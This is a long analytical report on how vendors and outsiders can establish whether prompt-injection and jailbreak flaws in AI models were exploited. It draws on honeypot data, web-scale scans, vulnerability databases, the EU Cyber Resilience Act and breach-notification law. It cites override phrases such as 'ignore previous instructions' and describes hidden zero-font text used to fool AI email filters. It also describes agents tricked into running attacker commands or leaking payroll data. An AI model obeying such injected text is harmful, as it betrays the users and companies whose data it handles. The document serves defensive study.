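A honeypot is a decoy system that looks like a real target and records what visitors do to it. It has no legitimate users, so nearly every visit is suspicious. Its owner can publish the results without asking an AI vendor.

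GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, ran decoys of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models locally, and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of these, or 88%, in eleven days. They requested at least 73 models, apparently to find misconfigured servers that would give them access to commercial models at someone else's expense. The messages were harmless. The most common was "hi", and another was a question about how many states the United States has.

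GreyNoise attributes this scan to a professional attacker who was building a list of targets. It thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind the only other campaign it describes, which tried to make servers connect to outside addresses. GreyNoise calls all 91,403 sessions attacks, but perhaps few of them count as exploitation under CISA's rules, which exclude scanning and security research.

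The sessions recorded by decoy servers are even weaker evidence about flaws in models. Anyone who scans the internet for exposed servers will eventually come across a decoy, but someone who wants to jailbreak Claude or ChatGPT opens an account with the vendor, where no outsider can put a decoy. A decoy could offer an open-weight model and record attempts to jailbreak it, but an attacker who is content with such a model can download one and remove its safeguards in private.

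Even when attackers target a model's behaviour, a decoy may record only the effects. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers decoys of several popular tools for building AI applications. On some of them, Wiz saw commands that contacted an attacker's server, and concluded that someone had used prompt injection to make an AI agent run them. Wiz had not captured the prompts, so it published a reconstruction of what one probably looked like. This evidence shows that attackers try prompt injection against exposed agents, but it would not be enough for a vendor to identify which flaw they used.

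Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* gives a partial view of how criminals use models once they have access. Zenity's decoys recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts, and the company found intruders using hijacked AI endpoints to run their own hacking agents against real targets. A decoy's owner may be able to read intruders' requests to the model. But intruders who can use somebody else's unprotected model don't need the jailbreak a vendor is investigating.

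### Planting markers among real data

A company can also plant a trap in its own data. In the example of the accountant whose assistant leaked the payroll figures, the company could add a file with a fake password that works nowhere but triggers an alert when somebody tries it. If an injected email makes the assistant leak this file and the thief tries the password, the company learns of the theft without any AI logs. Unlike a text search, this method works however the attacker worded the injection.

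An alert from a marked file wouldn't show whether the file had leaked through the AI assistant, a dishonest employee or ordinary malware. A thief who took only unmarked files, such as the payroll, would never trigger it. An author can also use a marker to test for memorised training data, by publishing a made-up sentence and checking whether a model later reproduces it. A match would show that the model can leak the sentence, but not that anyone else has extracted it.

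For a jailbreak there is usually nothing to mark, because the attacker wants the model's help and not somebody's data.

### Injection text on public web pages

Indirect prompt injection is unusual among model-level flaws because some of the attacks are publicly visible. An attacker targeting AI agents that browse the web has to put malicious instructions on a page, where researchers can look for them.

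Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran the largest such search with published counts, reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They also used two search engines for internet-connected machines. They reviewed 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 as instructions to an AI system. The rest were harmless, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection that contain the same phrases.

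Most of the instructions were not attempts to steal anything. Some served more than one purpose, so the counts overlap:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense.
- 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text.
- 3,096 tried to expose AI bots, for example by telling them to include a certain word in a form.
- 1,521 promoted a product, a website or a job candidate, or asked for a good review.
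- 13 tried to extract data. Nine of these asked for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and four for other secrets.

Google's security researchers reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after scanning several versions of the same archive. They found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to influence search results. They saw few injections aimed at data theft, and the example they published was a website author's experiment. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very low base.

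Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found two criminal campaigns that hid instructions in web pages. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that identical templates on several domains suggested organised tooling.

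These findings can refute a claim that nobody attempts indirect prompt injection in the wild. They rarely refute a particular vendor's claim, because a hidden instruction on a page doesn't show which assistants read it or what they did. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text. The test used only summaries, so it doesn't measure how often an agent with access to someone's email would obey.

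The scans also have gaps. Searching for known phrases misses new ones, as well as instructions in other languages or in images. Common Crawl leaves out most pages behind a login, including much of social media. A site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound, and careful attackers are the most likely to be missing from it.

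Unlike vendors' logs, public archives aren't deleted after 30 days. Khodayari and colleagues took the affected pages they had found in Common Crawl and looked up older copies in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. Live pages are less reliable. In January 2026, about three months after the crawl, the researchers rechecked injections in the visible structure of pages and found that 34% were gone. An investigator who learns of a planted page should therefore save a copy at once.

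### Injection text in email

Email is harder for outsiders to study because only the sender, the recipient and the companies that handle or filter messages can see them. The public evidence therefore comes mainly from email security companies.

Sublime Security, one of them, reported in May 2026 that most injections in the mail it sees are aimed at security filters that use AI. The attackers are trying to get a scam message classified as harmless, not to make an assistant do something for them. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* describes how scammers pad a message with innocent text, such as an old Adidas newsletter or a passage from a romance novel, and hide that text from people by setting the font size to zero or matching the background colour.

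A month later, Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, reported that these attacks still made up almost all the injections Sublime was seeing. They had also found a more elaborate injection, with hidden text disguised as data from the user's browser. It too came in an ordinary phishing email and was meant to fool a security scanner.

Sublime considers attacks on AI mailbox assistants mostly proof of concept and expects few of them until such assistants become common. This is useful evidence against mass exploitation of a flaw like EchoLeak by email, but much weaker evidence against one carefully written email to one company. Sublime sees only its own customers' mail, and an injection that reads like a normal business message, with no phishing link, might not stand out.

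### Criminal forums and researchers

A criminal who has a working jailbreak or injection tool may offer it for sale on an underground forum. More people then probably have it, so the vendor should start from a higher prior probability of exploitation. But an advertisement is poor evidence that anyone succeeded, because the seller may be lying to attract customers. Outsiders searching forums will also miss techniques that capable groups keep to themselves, which they have good reason to do when a technique is valuable.

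Researchers' reports can cover every type of flaw, including ones that leave no victim. A researcher can show that a flaw works, and sometimes that it already worked on an earlier date, which helps establish when the exposure window began. If two teams find the same flaw independently, that is some reason to think attackers could have found it too. But researchers' evidence shows only what somebody could have done, unless they come across an attacker's page, server or message, as Zscaler did.

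### What silence is worth

One confirmed case is enough to refute "it was not exploited" if somebody can connect the case to the vendor. On July 16, Hugging Face could have refuted a claim that no AI agent had ever broken into a company, but not yet a claim that no OpenAI model had done so, which would also have been false.

The more likely outsiders are to notice and report an attack, the more a lack of reports supports the vendor's denial. Suppose the prior probability of an attack through an injection flaw is 20%, and each victim would have an independent 5% chance of discovering the attack and making it public. If the attack would have hit one company, a lack of reports lowers the probability only to about 19%. If it would have hit 100 companies, the chance that none would report it is only 0.6%, so a lack of reports lowers the probability to about 0.15%. Under these assumptions, a lack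 of reports is good evidence against mass exploitation but very weak evidence against an attack on a single company.

Companies' chances of detecting an attack may not be independent either. While Copilot was leaving file accesses out of its audit log, every customer who relied on that log was unable to see them. The absence of reports from a hundred companies might then be little better evidence that no attack occurred than the absence of a report from one.

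Outsiders have little chance of finding jailbreaks in private chats, even when there are many. Suppose a thousand people separately get a model to explain how to make a poison, and none of them posts about it. No company has been broken into, there is no planted page to find, and no decoy was involved. If one of them later poisons somebody, the police may find the conversation on a seized phone. Until then, the vendor's logs are probably the only place anyone could discover what happened, and only while the vendor keeps them.

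## How does software security decide that a flaw has been exploited?

Outsiders learn much more about attacks on ordinary software than about jailbreaks in private chats. Since 1999 the security industry has built public systems that number flaws, record evidence that attackers have used them, and forecast which ones attackers will use next. Some flaws in AI products, including EchoLeak, have entries in these systems. A "no" in such an entry does not prove that nobody exploited the flaw, because the people who run the systems collect only evidence that exploitation has happened.

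| System | Who fills it in | What it records | What a "no", a low value or a missing entry means |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record | A numbering authority, often the vendor | That the flaw exists | Nothing about exploitation |
| Vendor's advisory | The vendor | Whether the vendor knows of exploitation | The vendor knows of none |
| CISA's KEV catalogue | CISA | Flaws with reliable evidence of exploitation | CISA lacks such evidence, or the flaw fails another entry rule |
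| VulnCheck's list | VulnCheck, a security company | Flaws with evidence from a wider range of sources | VulnCheck has found no evidence |
| Exploit maturity in CVSS | Usually the vendor | How far exploits have developed | No exploit code is available, as far as the scorer knows |
| Exploitation value in SSVC | CISA, or any organisation for its own use | The current evidence of exploitation | The analyst found no evidence and no public exploit |
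| EPSS | FIRST, an industry body | The chance of exploitation in the next 30 days | Attacks in the next month look unlikely |

### A number and the vendor's answer

A flaw usually enters these systems when a numbering authority gives it a CVE number. According to CISA, software vendors, open-source projects and research groups can become numbering authorities. The authority reserves a number and later publishes a record with a description and at least one public reference. The record doesn't have to include information about exploitation.

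Microsoft assigns the vulnerability numbers for its own products, so it wrote the EchoLeak record itself. GCVE's copy of the record shows that Microsoft reserved the number on April 9, 2025, two months before the flaw became public. The record also has a tag for "exclusively hosted" services, which run only on the vendor's servers.

A vendor that assigns CVE numbers to its own flaws can also decline to assign one. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number but refused one for the gap in Copilot's audit log, although customers had nothing to install in either case. A flaw without a CVE number can't enter CISA's catalogue or get an EPSS forecast. Flaws in a model's own behaviour often have no CVE number. The security company Expel tracks 50 CVEs for Anthropic's Claude, and it says the exposure is entirely in the tools around the model, such as Claude Code.

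The vendor normally publishes an advisory with the CVE record. The advisory may have a field for whether the flaw has been exploited, and Microsoft entered "No" in that field for EchoLeak.

### CISA's catalogue and a longer list

CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue if the flaw meets three criteria:

- It has a CVE number.
- There is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it or tried to.
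- There is a clear action for the affected organisation to take, such as installing an update or removing the product.

CISA gets its evidence from researchers, vendors and partners. SC Media reports that CISA also pays for threat intelligence, which includes sightings of malware and attacks on decoys. CISA accepts a vendor's own report of exploitation as accurate, but checks the original source for reports from news outlets or other companies. If it has doubts, it leaves the flaw out of the catalogue and makes an internal note. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but a flaw can be missing from the catalogue even though CISA has seen some evidence of exploitation.

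Readers can't always check the positive entries either. SecurityWeek found no public reports of exploitation for some flaws in the catalogue, although CISA confirmed that attackers had used them all.

The third criterion is hard to apply to a hosted service. Copilot's customers had nothing left to do once Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, so CISA might not have listed it even if somebody had proved an attack. But CISA doesn't apply the criterion strictly. In February 2025 it listed CVE-2024-49035, a flaw in Microsoft's Partner Center website that Microsoft had fixed on its own servers and had itself reported as exploited.

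A listing also affects whether agencies look for attacks. CISA (2026) issued a directive on June 10, 2026 that tells federal agencies which flaws to fix first. According to ExecutiveGov, the urgency depends on whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* lists the resulting tiers, one of which calls for forensic triage (a quick check for signs of a break-in) within three days. Agencies have less reason to search for attacks through a flaw that isn't in the catalogue, so they are less likely to find the evidence that would get it listed.

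VulnCheck keeps a longer list of exploited flaws. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the company added 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. It recorded who first reported exploitation of each one, which gave 79 different sources. Patchstack, which specialises in WordPress security, was first for 70 flaws and CISA for 19.

VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, and it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against them. Only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue, so a flaw's absence from the catalogue does not prove that nobody has exploited it.

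### Maturity scores and forecasts

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a base score of 9.3, and the record includes the optional code "E:U". In CVSS 3.1, which Microsoft used, E stands for "exploit code maturity" and U for "unproven", meaning that no exploit code is available or that an exploit is only theoretical. Aim had demonstrated a working attack, so the value makes sense only if it refers to code that other people could get.

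The code lowers the score. The scorer multiplies the base score by 0.91 for an unproven exploit and by 0.95 for an official fix. This gives 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 = 8.04, which CVSS rounds up to 8.1. If Microsoft had rated the maturity "high", the first factor would have been 1 and the score 8.9. The factor is also 1 if nobody fills in the value, so missing information is scored as the worst case, although readers of a vendor's advisory tend to take it as the best case.

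The rating combines whether an attack has happened with whether attack code is public, although either can be true without the other. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, matches "attacks observed" with a maturity of "high" or "functional" in *VFdPxA*. Version 4.0 of CVSS is clearer, with the values "attacked", "proof-of-concept" and "unreported", though "unreported" describes what people have reported rather than what attackers have done.

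The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Minimus, it uses signals such as available exploit code and online chatter among attackers. On November 16, 2026, EchoLeak had an EPSS score of 7.2%, higher than about 94% of scored flaws. That score is oddly high for a flaw that Microsoft had fixed on its own servers about 18 months earlier. It probably reflects what usually happens to flaws with a similar description in software that many customers haven't updated. Because EPSS only forecasts future exploitation, it doesn't address a vendor's denial that a flaw was exploited in the past.

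### What "Exploitation: none" means

CISA's entry for EchoLeak uses a third scheme, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It helps organisations decide how quickly to act on a flaw, and one of its inputs is the current state of exploitation. CERT/CC's *Exploitation* gives the official definitions:

- "None" means that there is "no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept".
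- "Public PoC" means that a typical exploit is public, for example in a well-known collection, or that the method of exploitation is well known.
- "Active" means that there is shared, observable and reliable evidence of real attackers using the exploit in the wild.

An analyst can enter "none" for exploitation without ruling it out. CERT/CC instructs analysts to choose "none" if adequate searches for exploit code find nothing. But attackers don't have to publish their code. VulnCheck (2026) found that roughly a third of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. An analyst who searched only for exploit code would have found nothing for those flaws, even though criminals were using them.

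The requirement that evidence be "shared" matters for hosted services. An earlier version of the definitions classed a flaw as "PoC" if somebody attested to private evidence of exploitation without sharing it, but CERT/CC has since removed that provision. If Microsoft had evidence of an EchoLeak attack and kept it to itself, no current value would fit, and an analyst unaware of the evidence would enter "none" in good faith.

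CISA entered "none" for EchoLeak on June 14, 2025, three days after publication. The definition of "none" doesn't require a search of Microsoft's logs, and the record doesn't mention the logs. The record does link to Aim's page about the attack, so CISA could have chosen "public PoC", depending on how much detail makes a method "well known".

CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* says the value can change at any time as new evidence appears. GCVE's copy of the EchoLeak record was last updated on November 3, 2026, but CISA's decision still has its original date, so readers can't tell whether anyone has reconsidered it. CISA made the same entry in December 2025 for a flaw in a Google security product, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-13428*. Google had upgraded every customer automatically, so the vendor would again be the most likely to have any evidence.

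GCVE lets users add their own sightings, and they can label a sighting "Not exploited". GCVE defines this label to mean that the person who reported the sighting did not observe exploitation, so the label does not show that the flaw was never exploited.

### How long evidence takes to appear

Three days is a short time to find an attack. The PDF edition of VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives the time between publication and the earliest evidence of exploitation for each of the 495 flaws. For 116 of them (23.4%), the evidence dated from the day of publication or earlier. Evidence followed within 31 days for another 75 and within a year for a further 156. For the remaining 148 (30%), it took more than a year to appear.

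On the third day after publication, at least 304 of these 495 flaws (61%) had no known evidence of exploitation, although attackers exploited every one of them. An analyst could correctly have entered "none" that day for any of these flaws that also had no public exploit.

We can't apply the 61% directly to EchoLeak. Many attackers start only after a flaw becomes public and target customers who haven't installed the update. Microsoft had fixed Copilot for everyone before disclosing the flaw, so any evidence that appeared later would probably have been of an older attack. The 116 early cases are a better comparison because they include attacks from before the flaw was public, the period a hosted vendor's denial usually covers. But they still include only attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

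### Bugs that AI found

Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Of these, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed exploitation, which is close to the rate for all flaws in the same period. The exploited flaws were ordinary bugs in software such as Windows, the Linux kernel and the publishing system Ghost. Because the sample doesn't cover weaknesses in AI models, the figure doesn't measure how often people exploit jailbreaks or prompt injections.

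The 1.3% is also a minimum. VulnCheck's chart accurately labels the other 98.7% "No Evidence of Exploitation", and Garrity warns that evidence often surfaces well after publication. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) adds that some of the main bug-hunting systems ran for only part of the period. Anthropic's Project Glasswing started in April, and similar systems from Microsoft and OpenAI started in May. Nobody knows what share of exploited flaws outsiders learn about, but if it is half, the true rate is 2.6%, and if it is one in five, the true rate is 6.6%.

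Many bugs that AI has found are missing from the calculation. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Glasswing, but Garrity could connect only 126 of them to published CVEs, one of which had confirmed exploitation. If attackers used any of the unmatched findings, VulnCheck may have no CVE number under which to count the attack.

Bugs in the software around AI models are a separate group. VulnCheck listed 28 of them as exploited in the first half of 2026 and saw attackers use 10 of them against its decoys. CISA's catalogue did not include two flaws that intruders used to get into Langflow, a program for building AI applications. The intruders stole credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

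Expel reports "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of the more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs it tracks, which is higher than VulnCheck's 1.3%. But Expel's evidence includes proof-of-concept exploits and EPSS scores, and CISA would count neither as exploitation, so the two figures can't be compared.

I think a vendor would be wrong to use a rate like 1.3% as the prior probability that somebody exploited its model. Model flaws differ from software flaws, and the rate counts only cases that outsiders noticed. Outsiders see much less of what happens inside a hosted model, so the confirmed rate for model-level flaws could be close to zero even if exploitation were common.

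### What outsiders can check

Suppose a hospital finds a strange program on one of its servers. Its security team computes the file's hash and notes the internet address the program contacts. The hospital shares these traces, called indicators of compromise, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Those with old logs can also look for attacks from before anyone knew of the flaw.

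Sharing indicators of an attack can greatly increase the number of victims who learn of it, even if few would notice it on their own. Suppose attackers have broken into 50 companies, and each has an independent 5% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is about 92%, but on average only two or three will. If one of them shares a good indicator and each of the others has an 80% chance of finding the attack when it searches, about 40 of the 50 will learn that they were victims.

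An indicator shows that a particular attacker was present, but not which flaw they used. To identify the flaw, researchers need a copy of the vulnerable software. They can run the suspicious program against it in a lab, watch how it gets in, and check whether the attack fails after the update. They can also compare the old and new versions to see what the vendor changed, then work out what traces an attack would leave in a log. VulnCheck's decoys also depend on such copies because they run the vulnerable software itself.

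Researchers also upload malicious files to shared collections such as VirusTotal, so someone who learns of a flaw this year can search samples from two years ago for code that exploited it. Finding such code can disprove a vendor's denial without the vendor's help.

Most of this isn't available for a hosted model. Outsiders can send it prompts, but they can't install it or put a decoy copy of it on the internet. Once the vendor changes the model, outsiders can't test the old version. For example, nobody outside Microsoft can run Copilot as it was in April 2025 to find out what traces an EchoLeak attack would have left on the server, so Microsoft would have to describe them.

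The shortage of independent defenders is harder to fix. An attacker who exploits ordinary software has to send something to the victim's machine, where the victim can record it. A jailbreaker sends their prompts only to the vendor. If Anthropic published the exact wording of a jailbreak as an indicator, other companies could search the conversations of their own staff and customers, but only Anthropic could search the rest of its traffic. Attackers can also reword a prompt more easily than rewrite a working program.

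Indirect prompt injection is closer to the exploitation of ordinary software, because the victim often holds some of the traces. A vendor that finds an attack can publish the sender's address, the hidden text and the address of the attacker's server. Customers can then search their own mailboxes and firewall logs, and may find attacks that the vendor's logs no longer contain. But somebody has to find the first case, and there is no public archive of prompts and planted emails comparable to the large collections of malware.

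Open-weight models have the opposite problem, since researchers can get all the copies they need but can't see what attackers do with the models on their own computers.

### A legal duty to report exploitation

The systems described so far rely mostly on voluntary reports. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) obliges manufacturers of hardware and software to report exploitation that they know about. The duty began on September 11, 2026, and includes products that were already on the market. A manufacturer must report each "actively exploited" vulnerability in its product to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It has three deadlines:

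- It must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation.
- It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours, with the general nature of the flaw and the exploit and any steps that users can take.
- It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. This covers severity, impact and, where available, information about the attacker.

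The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If it is too slow, the national team can inform them instead.

The Act calls a vulnerability actively exploited if reliable evidence shows that an attacker has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Unlike CISA's definition, this one doesn't mention malicious code, so it easily covers a prompt injection written in ordinary prose. But it probably excludes the failed attempts that CISA counts, because the Act's introduction describes active exploitation as a security breach that has resulted from an attacker's use of the flaw. The Act also exempts good-faith research.

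Jailbreaks are harder to classify. If a user tricks a model into helping with a break-in at a hospital, the hospital has suffered a breach, but the attacker may have had the vendor's permission to use the model for other purposes. If the user only obtains forbidden instructions, it isn't clear that anyone's security has been breached.

The reporting period starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware that somebody is exploiting the vulnerability. The law firm Jones Day (2026) explains that this requires a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment. According to Sorena's summary of the European Commission's answers, the Act doesn't prescribe particular monitoring channels. A manufacturer that doesn't search its logs may therefore never have anything to report, and one that searches them and finds nothing has no duty to tell anyone how it searched.

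It is also uncertain which AI services the Act covers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the guidance that the Commission adopted on July 27, under which software that runs remotely for its users regularly falls outside the Act. But remote processing does count as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for developing it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. DLA Piper (2026) notes that downloadable apps are covered, so companies have to assess whether the remote part belongs to the app. Applied to AI, the text suggests the following:

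- A vendor's own phone or desktop app is covered. The hosted model behind it probably is too, since the app is useless without it.
- The same model is probably not covered when people use it on the vendor's website.
- If another company builds an app on the model, its app is covered, but the model probably isn't, because the app's manufacturer did not develop it.
- Copilot inside an installed copy of Word is arguable. It runs on Microsoft's servers, but it also provides one of the program's functions.

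On this reading of the rules, which is not settled, the same flaw in the same model could be reportable when an attacker reaches a victim through an app but not when the victim uses a browser. The Commission has indicated that later guidance may address how the Act fits with the AI Act.

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a manufacturer need not report exploitation it already knew about before September 11, 2026, but must report exploitation it discovers later, even if the flaw was already known. If Microsoft learned now that someone had exploited EchoLeak in early 2025, it would probably have to report this, provided Copilot counts as part of a covered product.

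The public might not hear of such a report. Manufacturers notify the authorities through a confidential platform, and ENISA adds a fixed flaw to the European vulnerability database only if the manufacturer agrees. ENISA's first report on general trends is due by September 2028. Until then, unless the manufacturer or the authorities choose to disclose more, people who receive no warning can't tell whether the manufacturer searched and found nothing, never searched, or reported an attack on somebody else.

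## What does breach law require when a company cannot tell whether data was taken?

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer has nothing to report until it becomes aware of an attack. Breach notification laws require organisations to tell regulators, and often the people affected, when personal data gets into the wrong hands. These laws have long had to cover cases where a company knows an intruder was in its system but its logs are too incomplete to show whether customer files were copied. They differ on whether the company or its customers bear the risk of that uncertainty.

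| Law | What triggers a duty to notify | If the logs can't show what happened |
|---|---|---|
| US health privacy rule | Any access, use or disclosure the rules don't permit, unless the organisation shows a low probability of compromise | The organisation normally has to notify |
| EU data protection law | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Regulators tell the company to consider the worse scenario |
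| US state laws based on access | Unauthorised access to certain kinds of data | Knowing that an intruder reached the data can be enough |
| US state laws based on acquisition | Someone took the data, or the company reasonably believes so | The company may argue that it has no reason to believe so |

### The presumption in US health law

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, covers hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its breach rule, reproduced with later amendments in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), applies when someone acquires, accesses, uses or discloses unencrypted patient data in a way the privacy rules don't permit. The rule presumes that this is a breach, with three narrow exceptions, such as an employee's honest mistake that goes no further. To rebut the presumption, the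 organisation must show "a low probability that the protected health information has been compromised".

Suppose an attacker uses the planted email from the payroll example on a hospital, and a clerk's AI assistant puts patients' names and diagnoses into the image link. The hospital would have to weigh at least four factors:

- The first is the nature and extent of the data, including how easily someone could identify the patients. Names next to diagnoses are about as bad as it gets.
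- The second is who used or received the data. An unknown attacker is worse than, say, another hospital that got a file by mistake and has its own duty of confidentiality.
- The third is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data. The hospital's firewall log could show whether the clerk's browser contacted the attacker's server.
- The fourth is how far the hospital has reduced the risk. An honest recipient might delete the file and confirm it in writing, but an attacker won't.

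If the hospital no longer has the firewall log, it can offer little evidence on the third factor, and the other three count against it. It would have to notify the patients and the US health department, and the media if more than 500 residents of one state were affected.

*FACT SHEET*, ransomware guidance from the health department (HHS), describes evidence that can help rebut the presumption. An organisation might identify the exact variant of the malware, work out what it is designed to do, and examine its communications with the attackers' servers. The organisation must also keep documents that support its conclusion, because the rule explicitly gives it the burden of proof.

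An organisation can't escape the duty by not looking. It has to notify people within 60 days of discovering a breach, and the rule treats the breach as discovered on the first day the organisation would have known about it "by exercising reasonable diligence". The duty can also apply years later. MMG Fusion, which handled patient data for healthcare providers, reached a settlement with the health department over a 2020 breach. HIPAA Journal reports that MMG must now assess the risk from that breach, revise the assessment until the department is satisfied, and then notify all affected clients. An assessment made this late has to rely on whatever records survive.

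The health department introduced the presumption in 2013. Under the earlier test, which IDX quotes, an organisation had to notify people only if the breach posed a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm. When evidence was missing, that test tended to favour silence, whereas the presumption favours notification.

The rule still leaves much to judgement. Adam Greene, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine (2016), complained that it doesn't define "compromise", so organisations can't be sure whether to report a ransomware attack that locked data without taking any. The rule also doesn't define what probability counts as low. If a search leaves a 13% probability of compromise, two hospitals could reasonably disagree about whether that is low enough.

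### The GDPR and the worse scenario

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, sets out what a company must then do in EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Personal Data Breach Notification* (2021):

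- It must document every breach, however small the risk, including the facts, the effects and what it did in response.
- It must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Where feasible, it has to do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach.
- It must tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high.

The second duty works like a mild presumption in favour of notifying, because a company that wants to stay silent has to justify its view that a risk is unlikely. The regulation's accountability principle also requires the company to be able to show that it complied. *Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* lets a company send information in phases, so uncertainty is no reason to wait. If a company decides that a risk is unlikely and turns out to be wrong, the regulator can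 penalise it.

In two of the EDPB's fictional ransomware cases, the company logs all data leaving its network, and the logs show nothing leaving during the attack. The first company, a small manufacturer, had encrypted its files and kept a good backup. It doesn't have to notify anyone, largely because an intruder couldn't have read the files. The second, an agricultural company, had neither encryption nor an electronic backup. The EDPB warns that sophisticated malware can edit log files, so unless the company copies its logs to a central server, it can't claim that "the absence of a log entry proves the absence of exfiltration". This company has to notify the regulator, but mainly because it took five working days to restore its data, mostly from paper.

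When a company is uncertain what an intruder did, the EDPB tells it to consider the worse scenario when assessing the risk. The French regulator reasoned similarly about SlimPay, a payment company that had left customers' data on a server open to the internet. SlimPay argued that nobody had been harmed. According to ComplyCloud, the regulator replied that a lack of evidence of fraud did not change how the breach was classified, because the risk was real regardless.

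### Access or acquisition

Every US state has its own breach notification law. California's requires notice when an unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal data, or when the company reasonably believes this happened. Florida's requires notice after unauthorised access, and New York's after either access or acquisition.

Suppose the logs show that an intruder opened a customer file but not whether they copied it. Florida law treats this as a breach. In California, the company could argue that it has no reason to believe the intruder took anything, although a regulator might disagree. If the logs don't record who opened the file, the company could make a similar argument in Florida. Poor logging can therefore help a company under these state laws, but it counts against the company under HIPAA.

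Some states require a company to document its reasons for not notifying people of a breach. In Florida, a company doesn't have to notify individuals if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably concludes that the breach is unlikely to cause identity theft or other financial harm. It has to write down this conclusion, send it to the state and keep it for at least five years.

State breach laws also cover only certain kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, bank details and medical information. An intruder could read a company's correspondence about a merger without triggering any of these laws.

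### DPP Law's clean logs

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has fined a company that relied on a log search that found no sign of data theft. In June 2022, attackers got into the network of DPP Law, a Merseyside criminal law firm, and disrupted its IT systems for over a week. According to ITPro's *Hacked law firm 'didn't think it was a data breach'*, DPP reviewed its firewall and server logs and concluded that no data had left, although the firewall logs were incomplete at the time.

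On July 15, the National Crime Agency told DPP that 32.4GB of its data was on the dark web. Legal Futures' *ICO fines law firm £60,000 after dark web publishes client data* reports that the data included police body-camera footage and that DPP notified the ICO two days later.

According to the ICO's *Law firm fined £60,000 following cyber attack* (2025), DPP didn't report the incident until 43 days after becoming aware of it, because it didn't think that losing access to personal data was a breach. (ITPro counts the 43 days from the agency's call, but the dates fit only if the count starts in early June.) Under the GDPR, losing access is a breach, so DPP should have assessed the risk in June whether or not its logs showed theft. The fine also covered weak security. DPP disagreed with the ICO's conclusions and said it would appeal, according to the Law Gazette.

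### LastPass: "this incident"

LastPass sells a password manager that stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In August 2022, the company found that an intruder had entered its development environment, where programmers write and test software. On September 15, its chief executive, Karim Toubba, announced that there was "no evidence that this incident involved any access to customer data" or to the encrypted vaults.

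An attacker was copying customer data and encrypted vaults when Toubba made the statement, though sources differ on when the copying began. ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) dates the copying to between August 19 and September 22. A LastPass notice quoted in Alberta OIPC's *LastPass Technologies Canada ULC*, a decision by a Canadian privacy regulator, gives September 8 to 22.

The September statement may still have been literally true. The ICO divides the attack into two incidents. In the first, the intruder took source code and an encrypted key from the development environment, but no customer data. In the second, an attacker broke into a senior engineer's personal computer, obtained the other keys, and used them to copy a backup of the customer database from Amazon's cloud. The statement was about the first incident, but customers wanted to know whether anybody had their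 data.

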